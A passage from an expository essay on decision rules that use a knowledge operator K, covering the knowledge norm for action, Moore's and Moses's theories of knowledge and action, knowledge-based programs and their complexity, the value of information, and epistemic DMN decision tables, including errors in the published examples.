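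Programs like this also need an initial probability for every world, which the registrar may not have. And a condition such as "at most 0.1" still doesn't show the stakes. Finding the princess is worth 1, meeting a tiger is worth −1, and a safe door has a one-in-three chance of hiding the princess. An agent who had to open a door immediately or leave should open it if the probability of a tiger is below 1 in 4. The stricter limit of 0.1 makes sense because listening carries no penalty. If meeting a tiger were nine times as bad, the limit for an immediate decision would fall to 1 in 28, and the programmer would have to change the number in every condition.

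### Acting only on what one knows

Some philosophers think decisions should depend on knowledge, and not just because this is convenient. According to Hawthorne and Stanley, you should treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it. Their evidence is how people criticise each other. Suppose you have a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a first prize of $5,000, and someone offers you a cent for it. It would be absurd to sell it on the grounds that you will lose and a cent is better than nothing. You do not know that you will lose, even though it is almost certain.

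One of their cases is close to the logic of rules. A chef tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. An assistant who takes it out without knowing whether it is done has made a mistake, even if it turns out to be done. People thus read an ordinary instruction with an objective condition as if the condition had a K in front of it. In another case, Hannah's husband goes missing in a war, and after five years she reasonably assumes that he is dead and remarries. If he returns from captivity, he can fairly complain that she should not have remarried without knowing that he was dead.

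A defender of expected utility can explain the lottery case without mentioning knowledge, since the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. Hawthorne and Stanley reply with a case in which the ticket is worth two dollars on average and a buyer offers five. You should sell, but "I will lose" would still be a bad reason for selling. The example suggests that their principle is about good reasoning more than good decisions, and a rule-writer cares mainly about the decisions.

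Hawthorne and Stanley tentatively suggest turning the principle into a decision theory by maximising expected utility with probability 1 for everything the agent knows. Goldschmidt derives a theory of this kind from axioms in *Foundations for Knowledge-Based Decision Theories*. Like an epistemic decision function, the theory covers every knowledge state, but the agent ranks all the options in each one. Goldschmidt proves that the rankings satisfy seven axioms exactly when they can all be derived from a single utility function and a single probability function. In each knowledge state, the agent gives probability 0 to the worlds excluded by what they know, raises the other probabilities in proportion, and maximises expected utility. The theorem does not cover knowledge states with probability 0.

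Three of the axioms are Savage's, applied to an agent who knows nothing yet. Another is the sure-thing principle for separate knowledge states, as in the story of the businessman. One of Savage's axioms requires that the agent can divide the set of worlds ever more finely, so the theorem does not apply directly to a college with only six kinds of student.

The most controversial axiom is that if you know two options have the same outcome, you should be indifferent between them. Suppose you know that today is Wednesday. One option gives you an ice cream if it is Wednesday and kills you tomorrow if it is not. The other gives you an ice cream either way. The axiom implies that you should be indifferent, and that you should choose the deadly option if it came with an extra dollar. What you know has probability 1 in this theory, so the choice is the same however large L is. This makes the theory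 reckless, because it ignores the chance that you are wrong about what you know. The rule "act only if K[safe]" had the opposite problem of being too cautious, because it did not allow for small doubts.

Goldschmidt reports several replies. Some philosophers say that the offer of the deadly option is enough to make you lose your knowledge that it is Wednesday. Timothy Williamson accepts that rationality requires indifference, but thinks that good habits of thought require choosing the safe option. Moritz Schulz proposes that higher stakes require higher-order knowledge, so that you must also know that you know. Schulz's proposal would make no difference in a system like S5, where agents who know something always know that they know it, so a rule-writer who wanted to use it would need a weaker logic.

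Other critics reject the principle itself. In *Must we act only on what we know?*, Littlejohn (2009) argues that it can be permissible to treat something as a reason without knowing it. Schwarz describes people who decide sensibly on incomplete evidence, such as Mary, who does not know that Fred is to the left. Often all we can do is choose an option that has a good chance of success and only minor drawbacks. Defenders can answer that Mary knows that Fred is *probably* to the left, and that this is her reason.

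*The key to the knowledge norm of action is ambiguity* (Rich 2021) discusses a case from Mueller and Ross that is harder for this answer. Elvis is worried that rain will ruin his blue suede shoes. An umbrella costs him 20, and rain without an umbrella costs him 50.01, so buying is better if the probability of rain is above 0.39992. Given his evidence, the probability is 0.4, as he believes, so buying maximizes his expected utility. But nobody can judge the chance of rain so precisely, and he might as easily have believed it was 0.4 if it had been 0.39. So he does not know that the probability is above the threshold, yet it seems right for him to buy.

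Rich replies that Elvis knows only a range, for example that the probability is between 0.35 and 0.45. This requires a criterion that works with ranges. Rich adds 50.01 to all the outcomes to make them positive, so that buying is worth 30.01 and not buying is worth between 27.51 and 32.51 on average. An agent who compares the lowest averages buys the umbrella. With equal weights on the lowest and highest averages, Rich finds a tie, but only because of rounding; buying is better by 0.004. Rich thinks that how cautious Elvis should be is a matter of taste, so knowledge alone does not settle the decision.

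Applied to the safety problem, a known range can deal with tiny doubts without an exact probability. Suppose the agent knows that the probability of safety is at least 0.99. If L is 9, acting gains at least 0.9 on average, so even an agent who compares only the lowest averages will act. If L is 999, acting could lose 9 on average, so this agent will not. The agent's rule is

act if K[P(safe) > L/(1 + L)],

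with K now ranging over the probabilities the agent cannot rule out. The rule needs only a lower limit on the probability of safety, which an office with good records could often supply. An agent who knows only that the probability is somewhere between 0 and 1 will still never act.

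## Finding out before acting

An agent who cannot rule out danger can sometimes investigate before choosing. The registrar can write to the court that dealt with the divorce, and the college can interview the student. Rules for such cases have to specify what the agent needs to know before acting and give some account of when a test is worthwhile.

### Knowing that something works and knowing what works

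Suppose that one of the codes 1, 2 and 3 opens a safe, and that the agent does not know which. There are three worlds, one for each code. Some code opens the safe in every world, so

K[there is a code that opens the safe]

is true. But each code fails in two of the three worlds, so the statement

there is a code x such that K[x opens the safe]

is false. To be sure of opening the safe at the first attempt, the agent needs the statement with K on the inside to be true. The two statements differ in the same way as K[p or q] and "K[p] or K[q]". The rescuers in the miners problem have the same difficulty. They know that blocking one of the shafts would save all ten miners, but there is no shaft of which they know this.

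In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1980) built a theory of ability on this distinction. Planning programs at the time gave each action its own list of preconditions. A programmer could add "the agent knows the combination" to the list for opening a safe and "the agent knows the number" to the list for making a telephone call, but nothing would connect the two. Moore wanted one principle for all such cases, and proposed that agents can use an action to achieve a goal only if they know which action it is. The agent does not know what to do to open the safe because "dialling the safe's code" describes a different action in each of the three worlds, whereas "dialling 2" describes the same action in all of them.

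John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had earlier suggested that agents can always dial their own idea of the combination, and can open the safe if that idea is correct. Moore thought this condition was too weak. If the combination is 11-22-33, anyone who can turn a dial can dial 11-22-33, so the suggestion implies that even people who don't know the combination can open the safe.

In Moore's theory, an agent can achieve a goal with a simple action if they know what the action is and know that it will achieve the goal. For a sequence of actions, they need to know only the first step, and that after taking it they will be able to achieve the goal with the rest. Someone who has the code to a safe in a sealed envelope can therefore open the safe. They don't yet know which code will work, but they know that they will once they have read it. For a plan of the form "if p, do this, otherwise do that",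 the agent must know whether p is true when they reach that point.

Guessing can also be a plan. If the safe allows any number of attempts, dialling 1, then 2, then 3 opens it in every world. There is then a plan that the agent knows will work, even though there is no single code that the agent knows will work. If the safe locks permanently after one wrong code, there is no such plan.

### Actions that require knowledge

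Moore's theory is about achieving goals. Moses (2016) showed in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* that agents also need knowledge to obey a prohibition. According to his *knowledge of preconditions principle*, if p is a necessary condition for an agent to perform an action, then so is K[p].

Suppose a bank's cash machines may pay only customers who have enough money. A machine loses its connection to the bank and refuses to pay Alice, who has enough. The bank's rule does not mention knowledge, but the machine has to refuse because its internal state would be the same if Alice had no money. If it paid her now, it would also pay her in that case and break the rule.

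The general proof works in the same way. Suppose that an agent acts without knowing p. By the definition of K, the agent cannot tell the actual situation apart from some possible situation in which p is false. The agent would act there as well, so p is not a necessary condition for the action.

The proof assumes that the agent's own state determines whether the action happens. This assumption fails for a machine that tries to pay everyone but has a cash drawer that head office unlocks only for customers with enough money. The machine pays only those customers without ever knowing who they are, though head office has to know.

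Agents do not need to reason about knowledge for the principle to apply. In Moses's sense, a machine knows p if p is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in the same state. What it knows therefore depends on how the rest of the system behaves. In one of Moses's examples, four computers are in a line, each with a number, and the first must print the largest number and nothing else. Its own number is 75, and it receives the number 100 from its neighbour. If each computer passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, the first computer knows that 100 is the largest. If the neighbour only reports its own number, the first computer does not know this, because a computer further down the line could have 150.

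Under this principle, the rule "permit the marriage only if the person is not married" already requires the registrar to know that the person is not married, K[not married], even if the rule-writer leaves out the K. The rule "permit the marriage if and only if the person is not married" is stricter. A registrar can be certain of following it only if they always know whether the person is married.

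The principle applies only if the condition has no exceptions. In Moses's example, a legal system must never imprison anyone for a crime they did not commit, so the judge or jury must know that the defendant is guilty. If the system tolerates a few wrongful convictions, guilt is not a necessary condition for prison, and the principle does not require anyone to know it.

### Running a knowledge-based program

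A *knowledge-based program* is a plan in which the choice of branch depends on what the agent knows at that moment. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi introduced such programs in their 1995 book to describe how networks of computers should behave, and researchers in automated planning later adopted them. The programs combine actions with instructions of the form "if K[p], do this, otherwise do that" and "while not-K[p], keep doing this".

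The agent starts with a knowledge state and updates it after every action. A *physical action* changes the facts. The agent works out what the action would do in each world of the knowledge state, and the results form the new knowledge state. A *test* reveals something about the facts without changing them, so the agent removes the worlds that do not fit the result. At each branch, the agent checks whether the condition is true in the current knowledge state.

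Some actions both change the world and provide information about it. In *Action representation and partially observable planning using epistemic logic* (2003), Herzig, Lang and Marquis split tossing a coin into a blind toss and then looking at the coin. The toss turns a knowledge state with one possible world into one with two, heads and tails, and looking removes one of them.

Suppose a machine has two parts, A and B, and the agent knows that exactly one is broken but not which. The goal is for both to work. The following program adapts one for a three-part machine from Lang and Zanuttini's *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (2013).

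1. If you do not know whether A works, test A.
2. If K[A is broken], replace A.
3. If you do not know whether B works, test B.
4. If K[B is broken], replace B.

There are two possible runs, depending on the result of the test.

| Step | Knowledge state if A works | Knowledge state if A is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {only A works, only B works} | {only A works, only B works} |
| 1 | Test A: {only A works} | Test A: {only B works} |
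| 2 | No action: {only A works} | Replace A: {both work} |
| 3 | No action: {only A works} | No action: {both work} |
| 4 | Replace B: {both work} | No action: {both work} |

The agent never tests B, because the result for A also shows whether B works. Moore describes a similar test with litmus paper. The agent wants to know whether the liquid is acid but sees only the colour of the paper, so it has to know how the colour depends on the acidity.

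An agent who replaced A without testing it would apply the change to both initial worlds. The world in which only A works would stay the same, and the world in which only B works would become one in which both work. The knowledge state would be {only A works, both work}, so the agent would still not know whether B works.

The same program works from any starting state. An agent who knows nothing about the parts starts with four worlds and tests both parts. An agent who already knows that A is broken replaces it without a test.

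Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues (2020) give another version in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains*. They also say it works from any starting state, but as printed it does not. Its loop runs as long as there is a part whose condition the agent does not know, and each round tests the first such part and replaces it if it is broken. In the left-hand run above, the agent learns the condition of both parts by testing A, so the loop ends and the agent never replaces B, even though it knows B is broken. The loop should instead continue until the agent knows that every part works.

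### Why the programs can be short

In an ordinary plan, each branch depends on the result of the latest test. Anyone who knows the starting state can turn a knowledge-based program into an ordinary plan by working through all its possible runs in advance. For the two-part machine, the result is "test A; if it works, replace B, and otherwise replace A". Ordinary plans can therefore reach every goal that knowledge-based programs can, but Lang and Zanuttini proved that the ordinary plan can be exponentially longer.

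The proof uses a puzzle with n switches and a hidden list of requirements. Each requirement involves three switches, for example "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". The agent cannot see the switches' initial settings, but it can test whether a particular requirement is on the list and turn any switch on or off. At the end it must declare whether the requirements can all be met together. Declaring that they can is a mistake unless the switches meet them at that moment, and declaring that they cannot is a mistake if the switches met them at the start. The agent has just enough time to test each possible requirement once, set each switch and make the declaration. With ten switches there are 960 possible requirements, so this takes 971 steps.

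The knowledge-based program first tests every possible requirement. If the agent then knows that the switches do not meet the listed requirements, it declares that they cannot be met. Otherwise it goes through the switches one at a time. It turns a switch on if, for all it knows, that switch is on and the requirements are met. Otherwise it turns the switch off. After the last switch, it declares that the requirements can be met.

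This works because the agent knows nothing about how the switches started, so its knowledge state contains every possible setting. "For all the agent knows, the requirements are met" is therefore true exactly when some setting meets them. Each switch the agent sets narrows the possibilities for the others, but always leaves at least one setting that works.

The program is short because whatever computer runs it must solve a difficult problem to evaluate its conditions. Deciding whether a list of requirements like this can be met is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. If every n had its own ordinary plan that was short and quick to follow, we could solve 3-SAT quickly by running the plan for n on any list of requirements for n switches and checking what it declares. Most complexity theorists believe that this is impossible, but nobody has proved it, so the result depends on that assumption.

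A plan that lists an action for each knowledge state would also be too long, and this can be proved without any assumption. With ten switches there are 2⁹⁶⁰ (about 10²⁸⁹) possible lists of requirements. Each leads to a different knowledge state after the tests, so the plan would need an entry for each.

Loops make the difference even larger, because a short program can use the agent's knowledge state as a counter. With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ worlds and 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 non-empty knowledge states. Lang and Zanuttini's program visits all of these states in turn, adding or removing one world each time. To add a world, the agent performs an action that might change the facts to match it, and doesn't learn whether it did. To remove a world, the agent performs an action that turns it into another world already in the state.

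With five facts, the program goes through more than four billion knowledge states but needs only 21 yes-or-no variables. The next step of an ordinary plan with the same variables depends only on their values and the plan's current line. If the same combination occurs twice, the plan can repeat forever. It can therefore take at most its own length times 2ⁿ steps before stopping, where n is now the number of variables. As n grows, the counter takes far more steps than this, so no short ordinary plan can replace the program, even with loops.

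### The cost of running and checking them

The agent has to evaluate the K conditions while the program runs. Zanuttini and colleagues use the game Minesweeper as an example. In their program, the player keeps clicking any square they know is safe until they know they have cleared the board.

Suppose a Minesweeper board has four rows of three squares and two mines. The middle square of the second row shows that it touches one mine, and the square below it shows that it touches two. Both mines must touch the middle square of the third row, so the top row has none. One mine is in the left or right square of the second or third row, and the other is in the bottom row, which leaves 4 × 3 = 12 possible layouts. The player clicks the top-left corner and sees a 1. The mine touching that corner must be directly below it, which leaves three layouts.

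Deciding whether any square is certain to be safe is hard on a large board. The problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as showing that an NP problem has no solution. On the same assumption as before, no short plan always finds the safe squares quickly. The program also gives no help when no square is certain to be safe. A human player would then click the square least likely to have a mine.

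An earlier paper by Lang and Zanuttini with the same main title, *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (2012), studied how hard it is to check that a program always stops and always reaches its goal. That paper and the later ones give the following results.

| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Choose the next action | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a program without loops | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a program with loops | EXPSPACE-complete |
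| Decide whether a program of limited size exists, without loops | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |
| Decide whether a program of limited size exists, with loops | EXPSPACE-complete |

Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly with calls to an NP solver, where the number of calls grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Following an ordinary plan is much easier, since the agent only compares the latest test result with the branches. Zanuttini and colleagues think the extra computation is often acceptable because modern solvers are fast. The agent can also write out the ordinary plan, or the part it expects to need, before it starts.

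Π₂ᵖ is the class of problems where an algorithm can confirm a "no" answer by guessing a counterexample and checking it with an NP solver. For a faulty program without loops, the counterexample is a series of test results that leads it to fail. We check it by following the run and using the solver to evaluate each K condition. Checking an ordinary plan without loops is easier because we can follow its branches without a solver.

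The problem is Π₂ᵖ-hard because it includes questions of the form "for all values of one group of facts, are there values of a second group that make p true?" If a program tests the first group and its goal is for p to still be possible afterwards, the program succeeds exactly when the answer is yes.

EXPSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. A program with loops may run for a huge number of steps, but the checker can follow it by storing the current knowledge state, with one bit for each world, and a count of the steps. No method can check all such programs with only a polynomial amount of memory. Unlike the succinctness result for programs without loops, this result does not depend on an unproved assumption.

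These are worst cases, and an office that uses three or four tests can try every combination of results. Writing a short program automatically is a harder practical problem. Zanuttini and colleagues say it is still challenging and report that an earlier method for generating programs does not seem to scale up easily.

### Programs for several agents

Agents that have to coordinate may also need to know what the others know. Suppose several computers must update their copies of a database at exactly the same moment, and only after one of them has received a "go" message. By Moses's principle, each computer must know that the message has arrived. Each also acts only if the others do, so it must know that they know this, and that they know that everyone knows, and so on. Moses proves that the message must be common knowledge before any of them can act. If they act in a fixed order instead, each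 needs a chain of knowledge about those before it. The third, for example, must know that the second knows that the first knows of the message.

*Knowledge-Based Policies for Qualitative Decentralized POMDPs* (Saffidine, Schwarzentruber and Zanuttini, 2018) extends knowledge-based programs to several agents. In its main example, Alice wants to visit Bob by plane, but the air crew may be on strike. Alice and Bob agree on a plan in advance. If there is a strike, Alice takes the train. Bob listens to the radio and goes to the station if he learns of the strike, and otherwise to the airport. Alice also listens to the radio on the way. If it does not mention the strike, she knows that Bob does not know about it, so she goes on from the station to the airport to meet him. Her condition for doing so is K[Bob does not know that there is a strike], which places Bob's knowledge inside hers.

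Saffidine and colleagues prove that each extra level of nesting allows shorter programs for some problems. But they state the theorem as a stronger claim, that no program with less nesting can solve these problems, however long it is. This cannot be right, because they also show that agents can carry out any joint plan by branching only on their latest observations. They introduce the theorem with the weaker claim that no short program with less nesting can solve these problems, which is consistent with that result.

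With several agents, choosing the next action and checking a program that must finish within a given number of steps are both PSPACE-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Without a step limit, no algorithm can always determine whether a program for several agents will stop.

### What a test is worth

The repair program tests part A whenever the agent does not know whether it works, whatever the test costs. Suppose a new part costs 10. Without the test, the agent has to replace both parts to be sure the machine works. The test lets it replace only one, which saves 10, so the test is worth doing if it costs 4 but not if it costs 12.

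Decision theorists call this saving the *value of information*. It is the difference between how well the agent expects to do with and without the information. The agent usually needs probabilities to calculate it, but not for the repair, where the saving is 10 in both worlds.

Take the college's grants again, but suppose now that an interview reveals whether the student is eligible and that the college then makes the right decision. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and an interview costs 0.1. Let p be the probability that the student is eligible. Without an interview, the college approves the grant if p is above one half and otherwise rejects it, which is worth max(p, 1 − p) on average. With an interview, it gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Before its price, the interview is thus worth

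1 − max(p, 1 − p) = min(p, 1 − p),

which is above 0.1 only if p is between 0.1 and 0.9. The one-shot grant rules, by contrast, call for an interview whenever p is neither 0 nor 1.

| Probability that the student is eligible | Value of deciding now | Value of an interview | Better choice | Loss from the knowledge rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Interview | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.9 | Interview | 0 |
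| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | Approve | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.9 | Approve | 0.099 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Approve | 0 |

If the college has 1,000 applicants who are each 99% likely to be eligible, approving all the grants is worth 990 on average and interviewing everyone is worth 900.

An interview that costs c is worthwhile when the probability is between c and 1 − c. As c approaches 0, this range grows to include every probability except 0 and 1, so the knowledge rule is right for interviews that cost almost nothing. If c is below one half, the rule's loss per student is always less than c, so the rule does little harm when interviews cost little compared with mistakes. If c is above one half, an interview is never worthwhile, but the knowledge rule still requires one.

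Maximin has the same weakness. Deciding without an interview could be worth 0, while an interview is always worth 1 − c, so maximin selects the interview even if c is 0.99. Minimax regret does too, because the largest regret is c with an interview and 1 without one. To take c into account, the rule needs a condition on the probability, such as "interview if P(eligible) is between 0.1 and 0.9", like the probabilistic branching conditions in the previous section.

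Even a free interview with Mike, the minority student whose marks are either fair or high, would have no value, because it could not change the decision. Unlike the published table, the layered grant rules match the value of information in this case.

Real interviews can also be misleading. Suppose that the interview gives the wrong answer for one student in ten, whether or not the student is eligible. Following its result is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so an interview is worth holding only if p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If p is above 0.9, the college should approve the grant despite a bad interview, so the interview is worthless even if it is free. If the college had to keep interviewing until it knew the answer, it would never stop, because no number of such interviews rules out either world.

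Probabilities can also help an agent choose which test to do first. Suppose a machine has three parts and exactly one is broken, with a probability of 10% for A, 10% for B and 80% for C. A program that tests the parts in alphabetical order, and skips any whose condition the agent already knows, needs one test if A is broken and two otherwise, an average of 1.9. If the agent tests C first, the average is 1.2. The initial knowledge state contains the same three worlds whichever part is most likely to be broken, so the agent cannot choose the best first test from conditions with K alone.

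## What the knowledge-representation case amounts to

Other formalisms can also represent every decision rule, so the case for K depends on what it is like to work with. Marković and colleagues claim that rules with K express what their authors mean, that a small change to the problem requires only a small change to the rules, and that one set of rules can serve several tasks.

### Writing down what people mean

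The first claim is easy to accept for a single sentence. The company in the greeting challenge wants to write "Ms" to a woman whose marital status is unknown, and a row with "Female" and ¬K expresses exactly that. In a table of scores, a reader has to apply maximin to 20 numbers to find the same policy.

The match between sentence and row is less impressive because Marković and Denecker wrote the specification themselves, using phrases such as "if it is known that", and then translated it into tables. A company starting from its usual instructions would first have to decide which conditions are about knowledge. The notation also did not prevent an error in their published grant table, which assigns Mike an interview when their policy gives him the grant.

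Marković and colleagues also point to a case from industry. A laboratory at Flanders Make in Belgium helps companies choose glues. In *Knowledge-Based Support for Adhesive Selection*, Vandevelde, Vennekens and colleagues (2024) describe a program they built with the laboratory's experts. It covers 55 adhesives with 21 properties each, but the manufacturers' data sheets often omit some of these. The experts decided that if a property is missing, the program should use the typical value for that family of adhesives, and if that is missing too, ignore the requirement. One table from their workshops has a row that applies only if the bond strength is known. Conditions about knowledge evidently come up when experts describe how they work.

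According to Marković and colleagues, the adhesives project identified the lack of epistemic operators as a big problem. Vandevelde and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the Marković paper, name a different obstacle. Their reasoning engine required every property to have a value, so they entered −1000 for missing values and treated any other value as known. This works as long as every requirement first checks whether the value is known. Without that check, an adhesive of unknown strength would fail any minimum strength requirement and pass any maximum.

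With K, one rule could cover all 21 properties by rejecting an adhesive only if K[it fails a requirement], where K refers to the data sheets and the family values. That would be shorter and safer, but −1000 is enough for this program because a data sheet either gives a value or leaves it out.

### Adding to the problem

The second claim relies on John McCarthy's idea of elaboration tolerance, the ability to accept changes to a representation of facts without starting all over (McCarthy 2003, *Elaboration Tolerance*). His main example is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat them. The usual program describes each situation by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank, and searches the 32 possible combinations.

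Now suppose there is one oar on each bank, and two people can cross only with both oars. A human reader needs only this extra sentence. The program has nowhere to record the oars, so a programmer has to redesign it. McCarthy wants formalisms in which such changes can be made by adding sentences, and compares editing the existing formulas to brain surgery.

Marković and colleagues think utilities do badly by this standard. They warn that a tiny modification can require radical changes to the scores, which someone has to assign to every decision in every world. We can test this on the title problem by counting the changes.

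Suppose the company starts to record two more marital statuses. It addresses divorced customers like single ones and widowed customers like married ones. There are now eight worlds, so the table of scores grows from 20 cells to 40. All the new cells are copies of old ones. For example, the column for a divorced woman is the same as the column for a single woman.

The five-row table with K needs fewer changes, but they are easier to get wrong. "Single" becomes "single or divorced" and "Married" becomes "married or widowed", with the "or" inside the K. Row 4, which gives "Lady" to a woman whose exact status is unknown, now causes a conflict. If the company knows only that a woman is single or divorced, row 2 gives "Ms" and row 4 gives "Lady", so the result is an error. Row 4 must therefore require that the company knows neither "single or divorced" nor "married or widowed". The published notation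 has no "and" inside a cell, so the table needs a second column for marital status, with dashes in the other four rows.

A rule-writer who uses a comma instead gives each status its own K and gets no error message. For the woman known only to be single or divorced, neither K[single] nor K[divorced] is true, so only row 4 applies and the company writes "Lady", although "Ms" is right in both possible worlds.

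The hit policy "first", which Marković and Denecker use for greetings, avoids the conflict because rows 2 and 3 come before row 4. The company then has to change just two cells.

Suppose the company then introduces "Madam" for women it knows have been married at some time, if it cannot tell whether "Ms" or "Mrs" is right. "Madam" ranks above "Lady", which scores 2, and below an exact title, which scores 3. Marković and colleagues define utilities as ordinal numbers, and no ordinal lies between 2 and 3, so the company has to raise the eight scores of 3 to 4 to make room. If it allows fractions, "Madam" can score 2.5 and the old scores can stay. In the table with "first", the company only has to insert a row above "Lady".

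| Model | Adding "divorced" and "widowed" | Adding "Madam" |
|---|---|---|
| One score for each title in each world | 20 new cells, all copied | 8 new cells, and 8 old ones renumbered unless fractions are allowed |
| Rules with K, policy "any" | 3 cells rewritten and a new column | A new row, a new column and 1 cell rewritten |
| Rules with K, policy "first" | 2 cells rewritten | A new row |

The rules do better in this count, but the comparison is unfair because nobody has to write out utilities cell by cell. The company could instead list the titles in order of preference, with the people each one suits.

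1. Mr: men
2. Ms: single women
3. Mrs: married women
4. Lady: women
5. Customer: everyone

A title scores 0 for anyone it does not suit, and otherwise its score depends only on its place in the list. Maximin then picks the highest title on the list that suits the customer in every remaining world. The rules with K pick the same title under the policy "first". Both versions also need the same edits for the two changes to the problem, two rewritten lines for the first and one new line for the second. McCarthy remarks that a theory is fairly easy to change if it consists of separate components and the change only gives some of them new values. The list has this form whether we read it as scores or as rules.

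The warning about radical changes is right, however, for rules that use averages. With all worlds equally likely, penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 125 gave the same titles as maximin when there were two marital statuses. With four, they still do, but only narrowly. If a customer could be a man of any status or a single woman, "Mr" has an average penalty of 25.8 and "Customer" one of 25. If the company adds a fifth status, such as "separated", the average for "Mr" falls to 21.7, so the company addresses this customer as "Mr" even though its policy hasn't changed. To prevent this, it would have to make the penalties steeper. Maximin and rules with K don't have this problem, since neither depends on the number of worlds.

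The warning also applies to tables that use "unknown" as an extra value. To record every state of partial knowledge about a customer's status, a table needs one extra value if there are two possible statuses, but 11 if there are four.

But some additions are harder to handle with rules that use K. In one of McCarthy's variants of the puzzle, a cannibal who is alone in the boat steals it with a probability of 1 in 10. The usual solution sends a cannibal across alone four times, so K[the plan succeeds] is false, and it would be false even if the probability were one in a million. A probabilistic model gives the same plan a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of success if the four risks are independent.

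### Using one model for several tasks

A decision table usually turns inputs into a decision. If the table is written as logical statements, a program can also start from the decision and work backwards. Dasseville, Janssens and colleagues demonstrate this with rules for car insurance in *Combining DMN and the Knowledge Base Paradigm for Flexible Decision Enactment*. A user can select "eligible" for a car before entering anything else about it. The program then derives that the car must be a Golf, since the other models are on a list of frequently stolen cars. It also derives that the car is not a convertible, costs no more than $45,000, and has airbags at least for the driver and front passenger.

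The same rules can find the best policy for a customer who owns three cars and would like to include a grandson with a conviction for drink-driving. The policy can cover either both drivers and two of the cars, or only the customer and all three cars. None of these rules contains K. Logical statements can serve several tasks because they do not specify an order of computation, whether or not they include conditions about knowledge.

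With K, a model can represent what an agent must know as well as what must be true. The layered grant rules and the published grant table differ on what the college must know to award a grant. The layered rules require it to know only that the student either has high marks or has fair marks and belongs to a minority, whereas the table requires it to know which of these conditions holds. A clerk who used the table to decide which documents to request would repeat its mistake by asking Mike for his exact marks, which cannot change the decision.

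Scores can answer the same question, because maximin with the college's scores gives the same decisions as the layered rules. Scores also rank the options that the agent does not choose. If the company stops using "Lady", for example, maximin picks "Customer" for a woman of unknown marital status, because it has the best worst-case score of the remaining options. The five-row table has no row for her once the company deletes row 4, so somebody has to write a new one.

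### Tests by users and rival systems

Marković and Denecker compared epistemic DMN with four other systems on nine criteria of their own. Corticon, OpenRules and standard DMN all got the same marks.

| Criterion | Corticon, OpenRules, DMN | cDMN | Epistemic DMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record an exact value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record a set of possible values | No | Partly | Yes |
| Record that a value is unknown | Partly | Partly | Yes |
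| Record that there is no value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for a known value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test whether a value is known to be in a set | No | No | Yes |
| Test whether a value is unknown | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Test whether a value is known to exist | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Decide when inputs are missing | No | No | Yes |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the OpenRules solution to the greeting challenge, which gives "Customer" when the gender field contains "unknown". OpenRules fails this criterion only if "unknown" does not count as a missing input. The first eight criteria each concern a single variable. If a criterion required recording that a customer is either a single man or a married woman, the tables in which users of epistemic DMN enter what they know would fail it too. No criterion covers how long it takes to write a table or how often people misread one.

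The greeting challenge is also weak evidence that K is needed. It had attracted only one other solution in eight years, which could mean that it is difficult or that few people tried.

The adhesives project has been closer to real use. In one test, an expert spent about three hours reading data sheets to find an adhesive for a company. Vandevelde and colleagues then found the same one with their program in three minutes. In a second test, four members of the laboratory, two of whom regularly choose adhesives, tried the program on two past cases. They needed between 31 and 66 minutes for the two cases, one of which had originally taken weeks.

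The harder case included an operating temperature that the plastic part could not withstand. The program displayed a window listing the conflicting requirements, but none of the four participants knew what to do with it. Two quickly understood the cause of the conflict, but nobody resolved it alone. The participants were otherwise positive about the program, and one said they trusted it because it contained the laboratory's own knowledge.

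These results show that a program built on logical rules can save experts time. They are not evidence for or against K, which the program does not use. Vandevelde and colleagues leave to future work whether the experts can read and maintain the rules as tables, which is the most important test of the first two claims. Neither paper on epistemic DMN reports a user study or a test by anyone outside the group that developed it.

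### Checking the tables

After each change, someone has to check the table again, and people easily misjudge what a small change does. McCarthy originally wrote in his list of variants that four missionaries and four cannibals can cross in a boat that holds three, but five of each cannot. Joohyung Lee later showed that five of each can.

For ordinary tables, a program can try every combination of inputs. But the 768 combinations that Marković and Denecker count in the greeting challenge form about 1.55 × 10²³¹ knowledge states, which would take about 5 × 10²¹⁴ years to try at a billion per second, so they argued for correctness row by row instead.

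The argument that the tables always give a decision is short and convincing. In the title table, the entries for gender are "male", "female" and ¬K, which cover everything the company could know about a customer's gender when the record is consistent. For women, the entries for marital status likewise cover everything the company could know. Showing that the decisions are right is much harder, and the row-by-row comparison missed the wrong message in the last row of the message table.

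A better check would use a few well-chosen knowledge states. "Good Evening" is right in ten worlds, five evening hours in summer and five in winter. If the company knows only that one of these ten worlds is the actual one, the greeting should still be "Good Evening", but the published table gives "Hello". The table fails the same test for the morning, afternoon and night greetings, so four tests are enough to show the weakness.

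In 8,390,684 of the 280 trillion knowledge states about time and season, one greeting is right in every world still possible. The table gives "Hello" in 4,193,724 of them, about half. These "Hello" states all link the hour to the season, as when the company knows the standard time but not whether summer time applies. Users therefore cannot enter them in Marković and Denecker's software.

The usual checks for decision tables do not test for such mistakes. Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2018) count a table as faulty if several rules match an input or if none does. The original three-row title table passes this test, although it has no rule for a customer of unknown gender. Red Hat's *DROOLS-6986*, a request to the developers of the open-source rule engine Drools, goes a little further. It proposes checking that any table that allows null as an input has either a default or a row that matches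 null. A single default would satisfy this check, even if the right decision depended on which input was missing.

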